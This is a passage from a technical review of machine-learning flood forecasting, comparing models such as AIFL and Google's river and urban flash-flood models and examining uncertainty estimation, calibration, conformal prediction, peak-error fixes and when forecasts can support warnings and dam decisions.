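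Other statements about AIFL don't match these results. According to the paper's conclusion, the model identified about a third of 50-year floods, but the paper's table gives a recall of zero for them under both kinds of threshold. In an article on ECMWF's website, updated in August 2026, Taccari and colleagues report zero false alarms for all flood sizes up to 50 years, although the paper reports false alarms for 1.5-year to 5-year floods. The article describes the Storm Henk flood in Belgium as a 1-in-20-year event, but it was about a 5-year flood by the river's own records. The paper's tabulated results are the better guide in each case, and an agency that relied on the article would expect fewer false alarms than the model produces.

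With observed thresholds, AIFL's recall for 10-year floods was 25%, while Li and colleagues found 6% for Google's first model. These figures are not comparable, because AIFL had trained on records from its test rivers and Google's model had not, and because Li and colleagues pooled all the floods.

Taccari and colleagues compared AIFL directly with Google's first model on 1,218 rivers, but only for the whole flow record. Google's model had a median NSE of 0.62 and a median KGE of 0.68, compared with 0.52 and 0.64 for AIFL. AIFL did better on 43% of the rivers, including 55% of those with catchments smaller than 1,000 square kilometres. AIFL's KGE was below zero on 125 rivers, and Google's model also did poorly on 44 of them. Taccari and colleagues attribute Google's lead mainly to its several sources of rainfall data and to its training method, which estimates a range of possible flows.

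GloFAS has a reported median KGE of 0.70 at 1,995 calibrated stations, compared with 0.66 for AIFL. GloFAS was scored using reanalysis weather and AIFL using weather forecasts, so the higher score does not show that GloFAS is more accurate in live use.

### Flash floods in cities

Flash floods typically start within six hours of heavy rain, and most happen away from the gauges that river models need for training. In March 2026, Google added a separate forecast for flash floods in urban areas. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) cites World Meteorological Organization figures that flash floods cause about 85% of flood deaths and kill more than 5,000 people a year.

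Google used its language model Gemini to extract the places and dates of past floods from news reports. The resulting dataset has 2.6 million records (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026, *Introducing Groundsource*). The forecasting model, which Google labels a beta version, is another LSTM. It uses the past seven days of weather and a forecast for the next 24 hours to estimate the probability of a flash flood in each 20 by 20 km urban cell during those 24 hours (Google, *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?*).

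Each forecast covers a cell of 400 square kilometres, so it can't show which streets or streams will flood. The cell size comes mainly from the resolution of the global weather data. The model runs only where more than 100 people live per square kilometre, so each cell has more than 40,000 people.

Zlydenko and Cohen measured precision against the news dataset and recall against a separate list of major floods from the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System. They mapped the results by country on a colour scale that ends at 50%, and left out countries with fewer than ten recorded events. They conclude that the model does as well in much of South America and South East Asia as in the richest countries.

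By one estimate, the US National Weather Service's flash flood warnings have a recall of 22% and a precision of 44%, and Google's model performs similarly in many of the countries that flood most often. For this comparison, the American warnings were converted to the 20 km cells and 24-hour periods used for Google's model. US forecasters don't issue warnings in that form, so the figures are a poor measure of the service.

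News reports are also an incomplete record of floods. If nobody reported a flood, a correct alert counts as a false alarm. Zlydenko and Cohen checked 100 alerts on each continent by hand and found that many apparent false alarms were real floods, so the true precision is higher than the published one. Unreported floods also leave gaps in the training data, and many African countries had too few independently recorded floods to estimate recall reliably. The news dataset doesn't record how rare each flood was, so the published results can't show whether the model does better or worse on the most extreme storms.

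## Can a model tell users how uncertain its flood forecast is?

A neural network can forecast a range of possible flows and give each a probability. Over a full record, these probabilities are often close to right. In floods, however, the ranges tend to be too low, and in a storm unlike any in the training data, they may also be too narrow.

### Forecasting a distribution

An LSTM's last layer normally turns the hidden state into one number. To forecast a probability distribution, modellers change that layer to output the numbers that describe it. A bell curve needs two, one for its centre and one for its width, and both change every day with the weather.

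A single bell can't represent a storm that will produce either 10 mm or 100 mm of runoff. A mixture network can, because it adds up several simple distributions, called components:

$$p(y) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(y)$$

Here $p_k$ is the $k$-th component, and the weights $w_k$ are positive and add up to 1. If nine out of ten look-alike storms produce 10 mm and the tenth produces 100 mm, the network could put a weight of 0.9 on a component near 10 mm and 0.1 on one near 100 mm. The mean is still 19 mm, but the forecast also shows a 10% chance of a severe flood.

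*Uncertainty estimation with deep learning for rainfall–runoff modeling* (Klotz, Kratzert and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of estimating uncertainty in 531 US catchments. The most reliable was a mixture of three asymmetric Laplace distributions, which are sharply peaked curves with a tail that can be longer on one side. That shape suits rivers because the flow can exceed a forecast by far more than it can fall below it. For each day, the network produces a weight, a centre, a width and an asymmetry for each of the three distributions.

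Training minimises the loss $-\ln p(y)$, which is lower when the network gives a higher probability to the observed flow $y$. Suppose the forecast is a normal distribution centred on 50 mm. If the observed flow is 50 mm, the loss is 2.5 with a standard deviation of 5 mm and 4.3 with one of 30 mm. If the flow is 80 mm, the losses are 20.5 and 4.8. A narrow forecast therefore has a slightly lower loss when it is right and a much higher loss when it is wrong, so training widens the forecast range where past flows were hard to predict. The method assumes that future flows will scatter around the forecast as past ones did.

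Both versions of Google's global model forecast the same kind of mixture, but Cohen and colleagues scored only its mean, so the NSE gains they report don't measure whether the probabilities are right. The mean may also be a poor summary at the peak. When Klotz and colleagues scored the means of their mixtures, the median NSE was 0.78, slightly better than the 0.76 of an LSTM trained to predict one number. But the means typically underestimated high flows by 17%, compared with 4% for that LSTM.

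Google's uncertainty range may also be too narrow at long lead times. Google trains its model partly on reanalysis, which usually has smaller errors than a seven-day forecast, so the network may learn to underestimate the error a week ahead. Checking the probabilities separately for each lead time would show whether it does.

### Calibration and sharpness

A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. A 90% interval, for example, should contain the observed flow nine times in ten. But a forecast that repeated the river's long-run distribution every day would be perfectly calibrated and useless for warnings. Among calibrated forecasts, forecasters therefore want the sharpest, meaning the one with the narrowest range.

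To check calibration, hydrologists calculate, for each day, the probability that the forecast gave to flows at or below the observed flow. If the forecasts are calibrated, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the river's flow was often near or above the top of the forecast range.

Checking a model's uncertainty ranges over the whole record can hide failure in floods. If a 90% range contains the flow on 92% of 350 ordinary days but on only half of 15 flood days, it contains the flow on 90.3% of days overall. Klotz and colleagues warn that ranges too wide at low flow can compensate for ranges too narrow at high flow. Two of their four methods gave ranges that were too narrow at high flow.

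There are also too few floods to check a 90% interval precisely. A correct one would contain the observed flow in 18 of 20 floods on average, but it could easily do so in only 16. An interval that contains the flow 80% of the time would also average 16, so a result of 16 would not show whether the 90% interval was correct.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing a model only on the largest observed flows is unfair even to a perfect forecaster. Suppose 1,000 storms each have a 10% chance of causing a flood, and 100 of them do. The best possible forecast is 10% for every storm. The table compares this forecast with forecasts of 100% and 0%, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a flood, 0 for none). Lower scores are better.

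| Forecast chance of a flood | All 1,000 storms | Only the 100 floods |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 0% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

If forecasts are scored only on the storms that caused floods, a forecaster who predicts disaster every time beats an honest one, even though the honest forecast scores best over all storms. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) shows that scoring forecasts only on extreme observations is bound to discredit skilful forecasts when the outcome is hard to predict.

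A fair score has to include the storms that came to nothing. One such score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold $z$:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[y \le z]\right)^2 dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the flow will be no higher than $z$, and the bracket is 1 if the observed flow $y$ was no higher than $z$ and 0 otherwise. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error. Forecasters can emphasise floods by giving more weight to high thresholds, as long as they still include every day in the score. It is also fair to select days by the forecast, for example by taking every day on which the model gave a flood a chance of about 10% and checking whether one followed about a tenth of the time.

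### Measured coverage in Swiss floods

Baste and colleagues tested three probabilistic LSTMs in their 2026 study of 196 Swiss catchments. One produced a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution, one a mixture of three asymmetric Laplace distributions, and one a flexible curve through the percentiles of the flow. The mixture had the best CRPS, a score that equals absolute error when a forecast is a single value. Its median was 0.38 mm a day, about a quarter lower than the ordinary LSTM's 0.52 mm.

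The upper ends of the forecast ranges were too low. Observed flows fell between about the 95th and 99th percentiles of the forecast 2.1 times as often as they should have with the logistic distribution, and 2.4 times as often with the mixture. This check covers every day of the test, so the forecaster's dilemma does not affect it.

They also looked at the highest 0.1% of observed flows, which the ordinary LSTM nearly always underestimated. About 67% of these flows were below the 99th percentile of the logistic forecast, the level that the river should exceed on only 1% of days. That is better than the ordinary LSTM's single-number forecast, but it does not show how well calibrated the model is, because the test includes only days when the flow turned out to be extreme. For example, a forecast that always gave the river's long-run distribution would be calibrated by definition, yet all of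 the highest 0.1% of flows would exceed its 99th percentile.

Jonathan Frame, a referee in the journal's public discussion of the study, suggested that about 68% of observed peaks should fall within one standard deviation of the forecast, but even an ideal forecast would usually fail that test. The other referees' doubts about the 67% figure are still reasonable, since the calibration check on all days points to the same fault.

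A flood on the Reuss in June 2019 shows how forecasting a distribution can help. After 102 mm of rain in a day, an amount expected about once in 30 years, the river peaked at 32 mm a day, and the ordinary LSTM's forecast was 6 mm too low. The 96th percentile of the logistic forecast came closest to the peak, while even the flexible curve's 99th percentile was too low. A forecaster couldn't have known beforehand that the 96th percentile would be closest, but would have seen that a much higher flow was possible.

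The three models' forecasts also differ in spread. The mixture had the narrowest middle half (0.64 mm a day, against 0.80 for the logistic distribution) but the longest tails, so whether it was sharper depends on the measure. The referees Sandeep Poudel and Scott Steinschneider pointed out that Baste and colleagues had trained the models on different scores, so it's unclear whether the shape of the distribution or the training caused the differences.

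### Ensembles of networks

Modellers can also train several LSTMs from different random starts and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. This shows how much the forecast depends on chance differences in training, but it leaves out most of the variation in how the river responds. If all the networks have learned the average well, each will forecast about 19 mm for the storms that produce either 10 or 100 mm, and their close agreement will make the forecast look more certain than it is.

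Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble by running one network repeatedly with different random parts switched off. In the US comparison, it gave some of the sharpest forecasts, but its ranges were too narrow at high flow. Training a network to predict percentiles avoids the problem of ensemble members agreeing on the average. For the 95th percentile, the training score penalizes an underestimate 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the network learns to predict a flow that is exceeded about 5% of the time. *QDeepGR4J* (2025) applies this method to an ensemble of hybrid models and reports narrower ranges and coverage closer to 90% than from a purely machine-learning ensemble.

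The Swiss and US tests used recorded weather, so their ranges leave out the error in the predicted rain. A forecaster can include it by running a probabilistic river model on each forecast in a weather ensemble and pooling the results.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, produce whole hydrographs that could plausibly follow from the same weather. In training, the computer adds random noise to observed flows in many small steps, and a network learns to remove it. To forecast, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the weather. Each run gives a different hydrograph, and the spread across many runs estimates the uncertainty. The method doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution, but like a mixture it assumes that the future will resemble the training data.

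At Penn State, Yang, Ji and colleagues built a diffusion model that generates 72 hours of streamflow at a time (*Diffusion-Based Probabilistic Modeling for Hourly Streamflow Prediction and Assimilation*, 2025, since published in *Water Resources Research*). Its inputs include weather data and daily flow simulated by a hybrid HBV model. They trained it on data from 516 US catchments from 1990 to 2003 and generated ten hydrographs for each test period.

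With one source of hourly weather data, the model's median NSE was 0.774, slightly above the 0.763 and 0.756 of two hourly LSTMs. With three sources, it was no better than either LSTM. When it was given the true daily flow, its NSE rose to 0.966, so most of the remaining error came from the daily simulation. In *The techniques AI uses to create images can help predict floods* (Tkacik, 2026), Chaopeng Shen, who led the work, says that no single approach stands out as the best.

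The model can also use recent gauge readings without retraining. At each cleaning step, the computer replaces part of the generated hydrograph with the readings, and the network fills in the rest to match. Using five hours of readings before a 24-hour forecast raised the median NSE to 0.827. It also lowered the CRPS by 26% for the highest 10% of flows, but by only 8% for the highest 1%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the flow a few hours earlier may be of little help in predicting the most extreme peaks.

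The version without gauge readings forecast the peak too low in all four floods shown in detail. Its lead over the LSTMs on the CRPS also shrank for the rarest flows, and its lead over one LSTM was not statistically significant for the highest 0.2% of flows. These scores cover only flows that turned out high, so they favour any model that leans towards large floods. The CRPS doesn't measure how often a 90% interval contains the flow. Ten hydrographs are too few to estimate such an interval well, because an outcome with a 5% chance is missing from all ten about 60% of the time.

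### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a safety margin to any forecast. The forecaster records how far the river exceeded the forecast each day over a period that the model did not train on. With 99 such days, the margin for 90% confidence is the 90th smallest of these errors. If that is 4 mm, the upper limit for every future day is the forecast plus 4 mm.

The method guarantees that the river will stay below the limit at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is. The guarantee depends on future days being like the days set aside, so that the errors from both could have come in any order. It applies to the average over all days, so the river can still rise above the limit in most floods. Some versions aim for correct coverage under each set of conditions, but they need stronger assumptions. *Topology-Aware Conformal Prediction for Stream Networks* (2025) bases its guarantee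 on errors that have the same distribution every day, but errors in river forecasts usually grow with the flow.

Ordinary conformal prediction also fails at the high confidence that flood protection requires. Ten years of data contain about 3,650 daily errors, which is too few to set a limit that the river should exceed less than about once in ten years. For any rarer flood, the method returns an infinitely high limit.

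Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) solve this in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* by fitting a curve to the largest errors and extending it beyond the data. They tested the method on the Aare, a river that has caused several major floods in Bern, by forecasting an upper limit for the next day's flow. They produced the original limits with five statistical and machine-learning models fitted to data from 1939 to 1951, then used ten years of data to set the margins and 38 years to test them.

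For all five models, the river stayed below the new limits at least as often as intended at confidence levels from 80% to 99.99%, whereas the original limits were mostly too low. The 99.99% result is weak evidence, though, because the river should exceed a correct limit only about 1.4 times in 38 years. If the river exceeded a limit twice that often on average, the limit would still have about a one in four chance of passing, with one exceedance or none.

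Pasche and colleagues left out all the data after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed greatly. That was reasonable for testing the method, but a forecaster working in 1999 would still have had to forecast the years that followed, including August 2005, when the largest flood in the Swiss training data occurred. Conformal methods can adjust to gradual change by giving more weight to similar days, as this test did for the seasons, but an unprecedented storm has no similar days to weight.

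### Storms unlike any in the records

A network learns from past errors how wide to make its range. If those errors come mostly from ordinary floods, the range may be far too narrow for a hurricane that brings twice the record rain. The LSTM's design adds to the problem, because the outputs that set the width come from the same bounded hidden state that limits how high an ordinary LSTM's forecast can go. Once that state stops responding to heavier rain, the network will give nearly the same distribution for 300 mm as for 1,000 mm, so its range can't widen for the more unusual storm. Poudel and Steinschneider noted that this saturation problem persisted in the probabilistic LSTMs of the Swiss study.

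The simplest safeguard is to compare the storm with the training data before using the forecast. A system could flag any forecast in which the three-day rainfall exceeds the largest amount in the training data. This check is easy to explain, but it misses unusual combinations, such as moderate rain on deep snow in a warm spell. The result also depends on whether the system compares the storm with the river's own records or with those of every catchment used to train the model.

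Disagreement within an ensemble is another warning sign, since networks that give similar forecasts where data are plentiful often give different ones where data are scarce. Klotz and colleagues propose a similar check for mixture networks, which is to apply dropout or add noise to the inputs and see how much the forecast distribution changes. They suggest it for inputs that forecasters mistrust, for example because such an event has rarely occurred. Either check could fail in an extreme storm. If heavy rain pushes every network to the limit of what it can predict, all of them may forecast similar flows that are much too low.

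A flag also gives forecasters less information than a calibrated probability. It signals that the stated range may be wrong, but doesn't estimate how much higher the river could rise.

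## Which changes to models and training reduce errors at the peak?

The best-supported ways to reduce errors at the peak are to train on more rivers with larger floods and to combine the neural network with a hydrological model. Recent gauge readings also help, mainly in the first hours of a forecast. Giving high flows more weight in training can raise forecast peaks, but it usually makes ordinary forecasts worse. Few researchers have tested these changes on floods larger than any in the training data. Most tested them on the highest flow of each year or the top few percent of days.

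### Making high flows count more

Modellers can multiply the squared errors on flood days by a factor $w$, so that training fits those days more closely. For the earlier example of ten look-alike storms, nine with 10 mm of runoff and one with 100 mm, the forecast with the smallest weighted error is

$$c = \frac{9 \times 10 + w \times 100}{9 + w}$$

| Factor on the flood | Forecast for all ten storms | Error in the flood | Error in the other nine | Average squared error, unweighted |
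|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 mm | −81 mm | +9 mm | 729 |
| 5 | 42 mm | −58 mm | +32 mm | 1,265 |
| 10 | 57 mm | −43 mm | +47 mm | 2,201 |

If the warning threshold is 50 mm, a factor of 10 turns the missed flood into a hit and the other nine storms into false alarms. The network still can't distinguish the storm that will cause the flood from the others.

The method makes more sense when the data do distinguish the floods, but the floods are too rare to influence training. That may be part of the reason for the low ceiling on the Swiss LSTM's forecasts. Baste and colleagues tried to raise the ceiling by adding a fifth of the largest squared error to the mean squared error (MSE):

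$$L = \mathrm{MSE} + 0.2\,\max_t\,(y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2$$

The new loss function raised the highest flow the model could predict but reduced overall accuracy. If it takes the maximum error over a training batch of 256 days, the day with the largest error counts about 52 times as much as any other. That day may not be a flood, because a faulty gauge reading or a storm missing from the rain data also causes a large error.

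Baste and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2024 study by Tanrikulu and colleagues on rivers in south-western Germany, in which emphasising high flows improved predictions of flood peaks but lowered overall performance. The two studies share an author, so they are not fully independent.

Martel and colleagues got a worse result in Quebec when they copied each day in the top 1% of flows into an LSTM's training data ten times, which has much the same effect as giving those days ten times the weight. They compared this version with six other versions of the LSTM on 88 catchments, scoring each on the highest daily flow of every year in a later test period. It had the largest peak errors of the seven, larger than those of HYDROTEL, the process-based model that the province uses for forecasting. They call their copying method rudimentary and suggest that creating artificial examples might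 work better.

Other loss functions have had mixed results. In *Flood Classification and Improved Loss Function by Combining Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues report that a modified loss reduced the relative error of the peak water level by 0.26% in a small mountain catchment in China. On a peak of 5 metres, that is at most 1.3 cm. *Enhanced LSTM Model for Daily Runoff Prediction in the Upper Huai River* reports a mean NSE of 0.873 for floods with a specially designed loss, better than four conceptual models and several other machine-learning models, though only in a single river basin.

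The right setting is also hard to transfer from one dataset to another. *Comparing skill of historical rainfall data based monsoon rainfall prediction in India* (2024) describes a loss for rainfall forecasts that raises underestimates to the power 1.5 and leaves overestimates unchanged. The researchers chose 1.5 by trial, because higher powers made forecast peaks much too high and lower powers made them too low. With this loss, the forecast in the ten-storm example is 64 mm if runoff is measured in millimetres but 10 mm if it is measured in centimetres.

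A safer variant gives more weight to certain rivers instead of certain days. *Deep Learning Framework for High-Resolution Hydrological Forecasting Using Hydrometric Data*, a thesis from York University in Toronto, found that networks trained on many sites with one fixed loss fitted steady rivers well and fast-responding ones poorly. Regularly adjusting each site's weight in the loss according to its recent accuracy extended the useful lead time on the fast rivers. Because all the days on a river keep the same weight, this does not push its forecasts upwards, but it may somewhat reduce accuracy on the steady rivers.

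### More rivers and larger floods

Adding rivers to the training data gives the network more examples of floods without distorting the forecasts. Kratzert and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on all 531 of their US catchments together gave the best overall scores. In Quebec, Martel and colleagues added 500 catchments from elsewhere in eastern North America to their 88, keeping the same weather variables and network design. The overall score improved, as in the US study, and errors on annual peaks also fell.

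The Quebec test is still mild. By definition, nine out of ten annual peaks are smaller than the 10-year flood. Snowmelt also causes most floods on these rivers, usually one each spring, and Martel and colleagues caution that results could differ on rain-fed rivers.

The benefit of extra training data depends on which floods it contains. Scherer, Usmann and colleagues (2023), in *Peak Hydrological Event Simulation with Deep Learning*, found that training on more events made little difference overall but greatly improved the simulation of a flood in June 2015. The added events included floods larger than that one, so the network no longer had to extrapolate.

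The Swiss experiments show a similar limit. Baste and colleagues added the US catchments to their training data, which brought in larger floods but no daily rain heavier than the 234 mm already recorded in Switzerland. The network's forecasts stayed far below the largest flood.

Combining datasets can also mean losing inputs. The Swiss and US records did not share all the same variables, so the joint network had three weather inputs instead of five and 12 catchment attributes instead of 22. It lost the data on sunshine and snow, which can matter for snowmelt floods. Adding rivers doesn't always help, either. On ungauged rivers, Google's second global model improved because of GraphCast's weather forecasts, not because of its extra gauges.

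### Invented storms

If the records contain too few extreme storms, researchers can generate more. StormGen, the model in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), takes six hours of observed rain and a chosen duration and intensity, and generates many possible versions of the rest of the storm. To test whether it could generate storms more extreme than those it was trained on, the researchers withheld from training the 96 storm records with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They generated 32 versions of each, giving the model only the storm's first hours and a general setting for extreme storms.

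Training a river-forecasting network on invented storms would require a hydrological model to calculate the floods, because no gauge has measured them. The network would then learn that model's response to extreme rain, including errors like GSSHA's peak for Harvey, which was far too high. Baste and colleagues suggest combining a weather generator with a conventional hydrological model in this way, but did not test it.

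Surge forecasters have gone further and trained networks on invented hurricanes, because a physics-based model can calculate the surge each one would cause. But the network that Zhao and colleagues trained this way still forecast surges that were too low, so adding extreme examples doesn't remove the smoothing caused by squared error.

*PACT* (2026) describes another network that imitates a surge model, with changes aimed at this problem. It has a separate output layer for extreme surges. Its loss adds two terms to the ordinary squared error, which are the squared error on the most extreme samples and a penalty for errors in the rate of rise or fall.

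### Feeding in a hydrological model's forecast

A network can take a hydrological model's simulated flow as an extra input and learn to correct it. Of the changes that Martel and colleagues tested individually, this one helped most, both over the whole record and on annual peaks. Results were better still when they combined simulations from the hydrological model HYDROTEL with a second weather dataset and an attention mechanism, which lets a network give more weight to some past days than to others. Attention alone brought no clear improvement.

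The combined network beat HYDROTEL on overall KGE in 95.5% of catchments, but on annual peaks in only 72.7%. Among all eight models, the combined network had the lowest peak error in 28% of catchments and HYDROTEL in 18%. A forecaster could not have used a map of the results to choose in advance the best model for a given river.

The test favoured the networks that received HYDROTEL's simulations. Martel and colleagues had calibrated HYDROTEL on the entire record, including the years on which they scored the LSTMs, so its simulations could carry some information about the test floods. The effect is probably small, because the calibration adjusted only 11 parameters for each river.

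*Machine Learning for Postprocessing Ensemble Streamflow Forecasts* (2021) had already found that correcting a hydrological model with an LSTM helped. The hydrological model's flows were 13% too low on average, and the shortfall was larger at high flow. The LSTM substantially reduced this bias, and seven days ahead the corrected forecasts had an NSE up to 0.38 higher than an LSTM alone. Two groups have now found gains from this approach, although the 2021 scores cover the whole flow record, not just floods.

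An LSTM that takes a hydrological model's simulated flow as an input still has a maximum flow it can predict, because the simulation affects the output only through the LSTM's bounded hidden state. If the LSTM instead predicts the hydrological model's error, and the forecaster adds this to the simulated flow, the limit applies only to the correction. StormNet corrects ADCIRC's surge forecasts in this way.

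### Hourly steps, fast runoff and river routing

Tests on withheld floods give mixed results on whether hybrid models do better at the peak. Yang and colleagues compared versions of their hourly hybrid with two hourly LSTMs on the US benchmark catchments, which helps show which parts of such a model matter. The table gives median scores for 2009 to 2018. The low-flow error is the equivalent of the high-flow bias for the lowest flows, and both ignore whether the model's flows are too high or too low.

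| Model | NSE | High-flow error | Low-flow error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.710 | 13.4% | 51% |
| Hybrid without the fast runoff route | 0.706 | 14.0% | 50% |
| Hybrid without the long daily history | 0.643 | 13.9% | 69% |
| LSTM with separate daily and hourly parts | 0.726 | 16.8% | 38% |
| LSTM with one cell for both time steps | 0.716 | 15.4% | not given |

The hybrid had smaller errors than the LSTM with separate parts at high flow, but larger errors at low flow. An agency that manages both floods and droughts would have to weigh accuracy at high flow against accuracy at low flow. The two kinds of model used different rainfall data, which may also explain part of the gap.

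The fast runoff route lowered the peak errors but made the forecasts a little worse on other measures. The typical error in a river's total flow rose from 10.6% to 12.4%, and the KGE fell slightly.

Moving from daily to hourly steps made a larger difference. For observed peaks above 1 mm an hour, the hourly hybrid's median peak error was 36% to 42% lower than the daily version's. Much of that gain probably comes from avoiding daily averages. The comparison covers only 2009 and 2010, and most of the peaks were probably not rare, because they only had to exceed the 1-year flood.

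On large rivers, peak errors also depend on how the model moves water downstream. Many models spread runoff over time with a fixed curve, the unit hydrograph, for floods of every size. But a flood wave generally travels faster when the river is high. Yang and colleagues calculated the wave's speed from the flow in each stretch of river. In basins larger than 10,000 square kilometres, this reduced the median peak error from 40% to 32.5%. In the smaller benchmark catchments, the fixed curve did about as well.

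These comparisons between versions of one model are more convincing than comparisons between different models, because little else changed. But they all come from Chaopeng Shen's group at Penn State. The training data also included large floods, so they don't test how the parts perform in a storm larger than any on record.

### Separate models for floods

Some researchers train one part of a system for ordinary flow and another for floods. *A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Improved Short-Term Peak-Flow Forecasting* (2026) combines two models made of decision trees, one that forecasts flow continuously and one trained only on peaks. The combined system detected 87% of peak flows with a false-alarm rate of 13%, and had lower peak errors than the European Flood Awareness System. Peak flows can include modest floods that occur every year, so these results are weak evidence of how well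 the system forecasts rare floods.

*HydroFusion-LMF* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) combines five small networks, and another network sets how much each one contributes each day. Its mean squared error was 10.2% lower than that of DLinear, a simple linear model. The loss gives extra weight to flows above the 90th percentile, so most of the days it counts as extreme are ordinary high water.

The design would probably not help much in an unprecedented flood. The experts' weights add up to 1, so the combined value can't be higher than the highest expert's. The system also receives a flood signal only once the river is above the 90th percentile. In a flash flood that starts from low flow, the signal would come after the river had begun to rise.

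About 95% of the pixels in a typical urban flood map are dry, according to *Physics-Informed CNN-LSTM for Street-Scale Urban Flood Prediction* (2026), so a network can keep its average error low by predicting no water anywhere. To prevent this, the paper's loss function penalises errors on wet and dry pixels differently and adds penalties based on physics.

### Recent river readings

When a gauge shows more flow than the model predicted, forecasters can correct the forecast. The benefit depends on how long the error lasts. Suppose the model predicts 40 cubic metres per second, the gauge measures 50, and errors on this river shrink by 5% an hour. The forecast should then be raised by 10 cubic metres per second for the present, but by only about 7 for six hours ahead and 3 for a day ahead. If the river has not yet started to rise, there may be no error to correct.

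The diffusion model of Yang and colleagues inserts gauge readings into the hydrograph as it removes noise. Many other correction methods need separate training or must solve an optimisation problem for each forecast, but this one doesn't. Insertion alone can leave a jump where the readings end, so after every five denoising steps the model adds a little noise back and denoises the hydrograph again, repeating this five times. The same trained model works on rivers without gauges by skipping the insertion.

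Gauge readings helped much less for the highest 1% of flows than for the highest 10%, and the test did not separately evaluate floods beyond the training data. StormNet's corrections in Hurricane Idalia were also less effective at the highest water level. Both methods depend on a gauge that keeps working through the storm.

Flow measurements might also help repair the training data. According to Tkacik, the diffusion model can run in reverse to estimate the hourly rainfall that most likely produced a measured flow. These estimates could reveal storms that the rain gauges missed, but they would also contain the model's own errors.

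### Retrieving similar past events

A forecasting network can also look up earlier periods that resemble the present one. Rangaraj, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Foundation Models for Water Level Prediction in the Everglades*, added this step to Chronos, the pre-trained model that had done best in their earlier comparison. Their system converts the last 100 days of water levels, rain, evaporation, and gate and pump flows into a list of 512 numbers. It then finds the past periods with the closest lists, gives Chronos each one in turn, together with what happened next, and averages the resulting forecasts. Another version chooses past periods by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one series reduces uncertainty about another.

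They drew the past periods from records beginning in October 2020 and tested the forecasts on data from 15 May to 31 December 2024, which includes Hurricanes Helene and Milton. At seven days ahead, retrieving past periods by similarity raised the share of extreme days classified correctly from 70.2% to 73.3%, a relative gain of 4.4%. At 28 days, the relative gain was 14.1%. The table shows the 28-day scores at each station.

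| Station | Chronos alone | With similar periods | With mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP205 | 62% | 69% | 69% |
| P33 | 74% | 74% | 69% |
| G620 | 53% | 78% | 53% |
| NESRS1 | 43% | 43% | 45% |
| NESRS2 | 13% | 16% | 29% |
| Average | 49% | 56% | 53% |

Nearly three quarters of the gain from using similar periods comes from one station, G620, where the method classified about ten more days correctly. Those days may all belong to a single episode of high or low water. The mutual-information version made no difference at G620 and helped most at NESRS2, so chance may explain much of the gain at individual stations.

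Chronos alone caught 71% of extreme days at 28 days in the earlier Everglades test, which covered a different part of 2024. Switching tests therefore changed the score about three times as much as adding retrieval did.

Retrieval did not worsen the ordinary forecasts. At 28 days, it reduced the average error from 6.1 cm to 5.7 cm when past periods were chosen by similarity and to 5.3 cm when they were chosen by mutual information. Each forecast still took less than a fifth of a second. A larger archive helped up to a point, but searching all the records gave slightly worse results than searching about three quarters of them. Rangaraj and colleagues suggest that two periods can look alike and then diverge because operators open different gates or different rain follows.

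No other group appears to have repeated the experiment, and the scores combine the hurricanes with the rest of the test. Rangaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may shrink when the archive holds no similar event. Their archive covers less than four years, so it probably has no close match for a once-in-a-century storm.

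## When can warnings, gates and dams depend on these forecasts?

Neural flood forecasts are good enough to prompt low-cost early action and to alert forecasters to a possible flood. The evidence does not support relying on them alone to order an evacuation, set a gate or release water from a dam in a rare storm. In most documented uses, people make the final decision, often after checking a second source.

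### When it pays to act

Suppose that acting costs $C$ and avoids a loss of $L$ if the flood comes. If the probability of a flood is $p$, acting saves $pL$ on average, so it pays when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose a town can put up temporary barriers for €50,000 and so prevent €1 million of damage whenever the river exceeds 70 mm a day. Under the cost-loss rule, it should put them up whenever the chance of that flow is above 5%, even though up to 19 out of 20 alarms may then be false.

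The rule works only if the probability is right. Suppose the runoff from a coming storm follows a bell curve centred on 50 mm, with a standard deviation of 15 mm. The table compares the true chances of a flood with those from two models. Both models' forecasts are 10 mm too low, and the second model's range is also too narrow.

| Forecast | Chance of more than 70 mm | Chance of more than 90 mm |
|---|---|---|
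| Correct | 9.1% | 0.38% |
| 10 mm too low | 2.3% | 0.04% |
| 10 mm too low, standard deviation 10 mm | 0.1% | almost 0 |

The town puts up its barriers with the correct forecast, but not with either of the others. Over 100 such storms, the barriers would cost €5 million and prevent about €9 million of damage, so the low bias costs the town about €4 million. The distortion is worse for rarer floods, as the same 10 mm bias divides the forecast chance of exceeding 70 mm by four and the chance of exceeding 90 mm by nine.

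If every forecast were 10 mm too low, the town could lower its threshold to 60 mm. But neural networks usually underestimate larger floods by more, so a correction based on ordinary floods will be too small for the worst ones.

The avoidable loss also shrinks as the flood gets closer. If the barriers take eight hours to put up, even a perfect forecast six hours ahead saves little. The rule is based only on average costs, but a public authority may want a lower threshold when lives are at stake.

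### Public warnings and evacuations

The worst error in a public warning is missing a flood, because an unexpected flood can kill people. A false alarm wastes people's time and loses some of their trust. The exact height of the water matters less than whether it gets high enough to flood streets and houses, and a warning can allow for a timing error of a few hours by giving a range of times.

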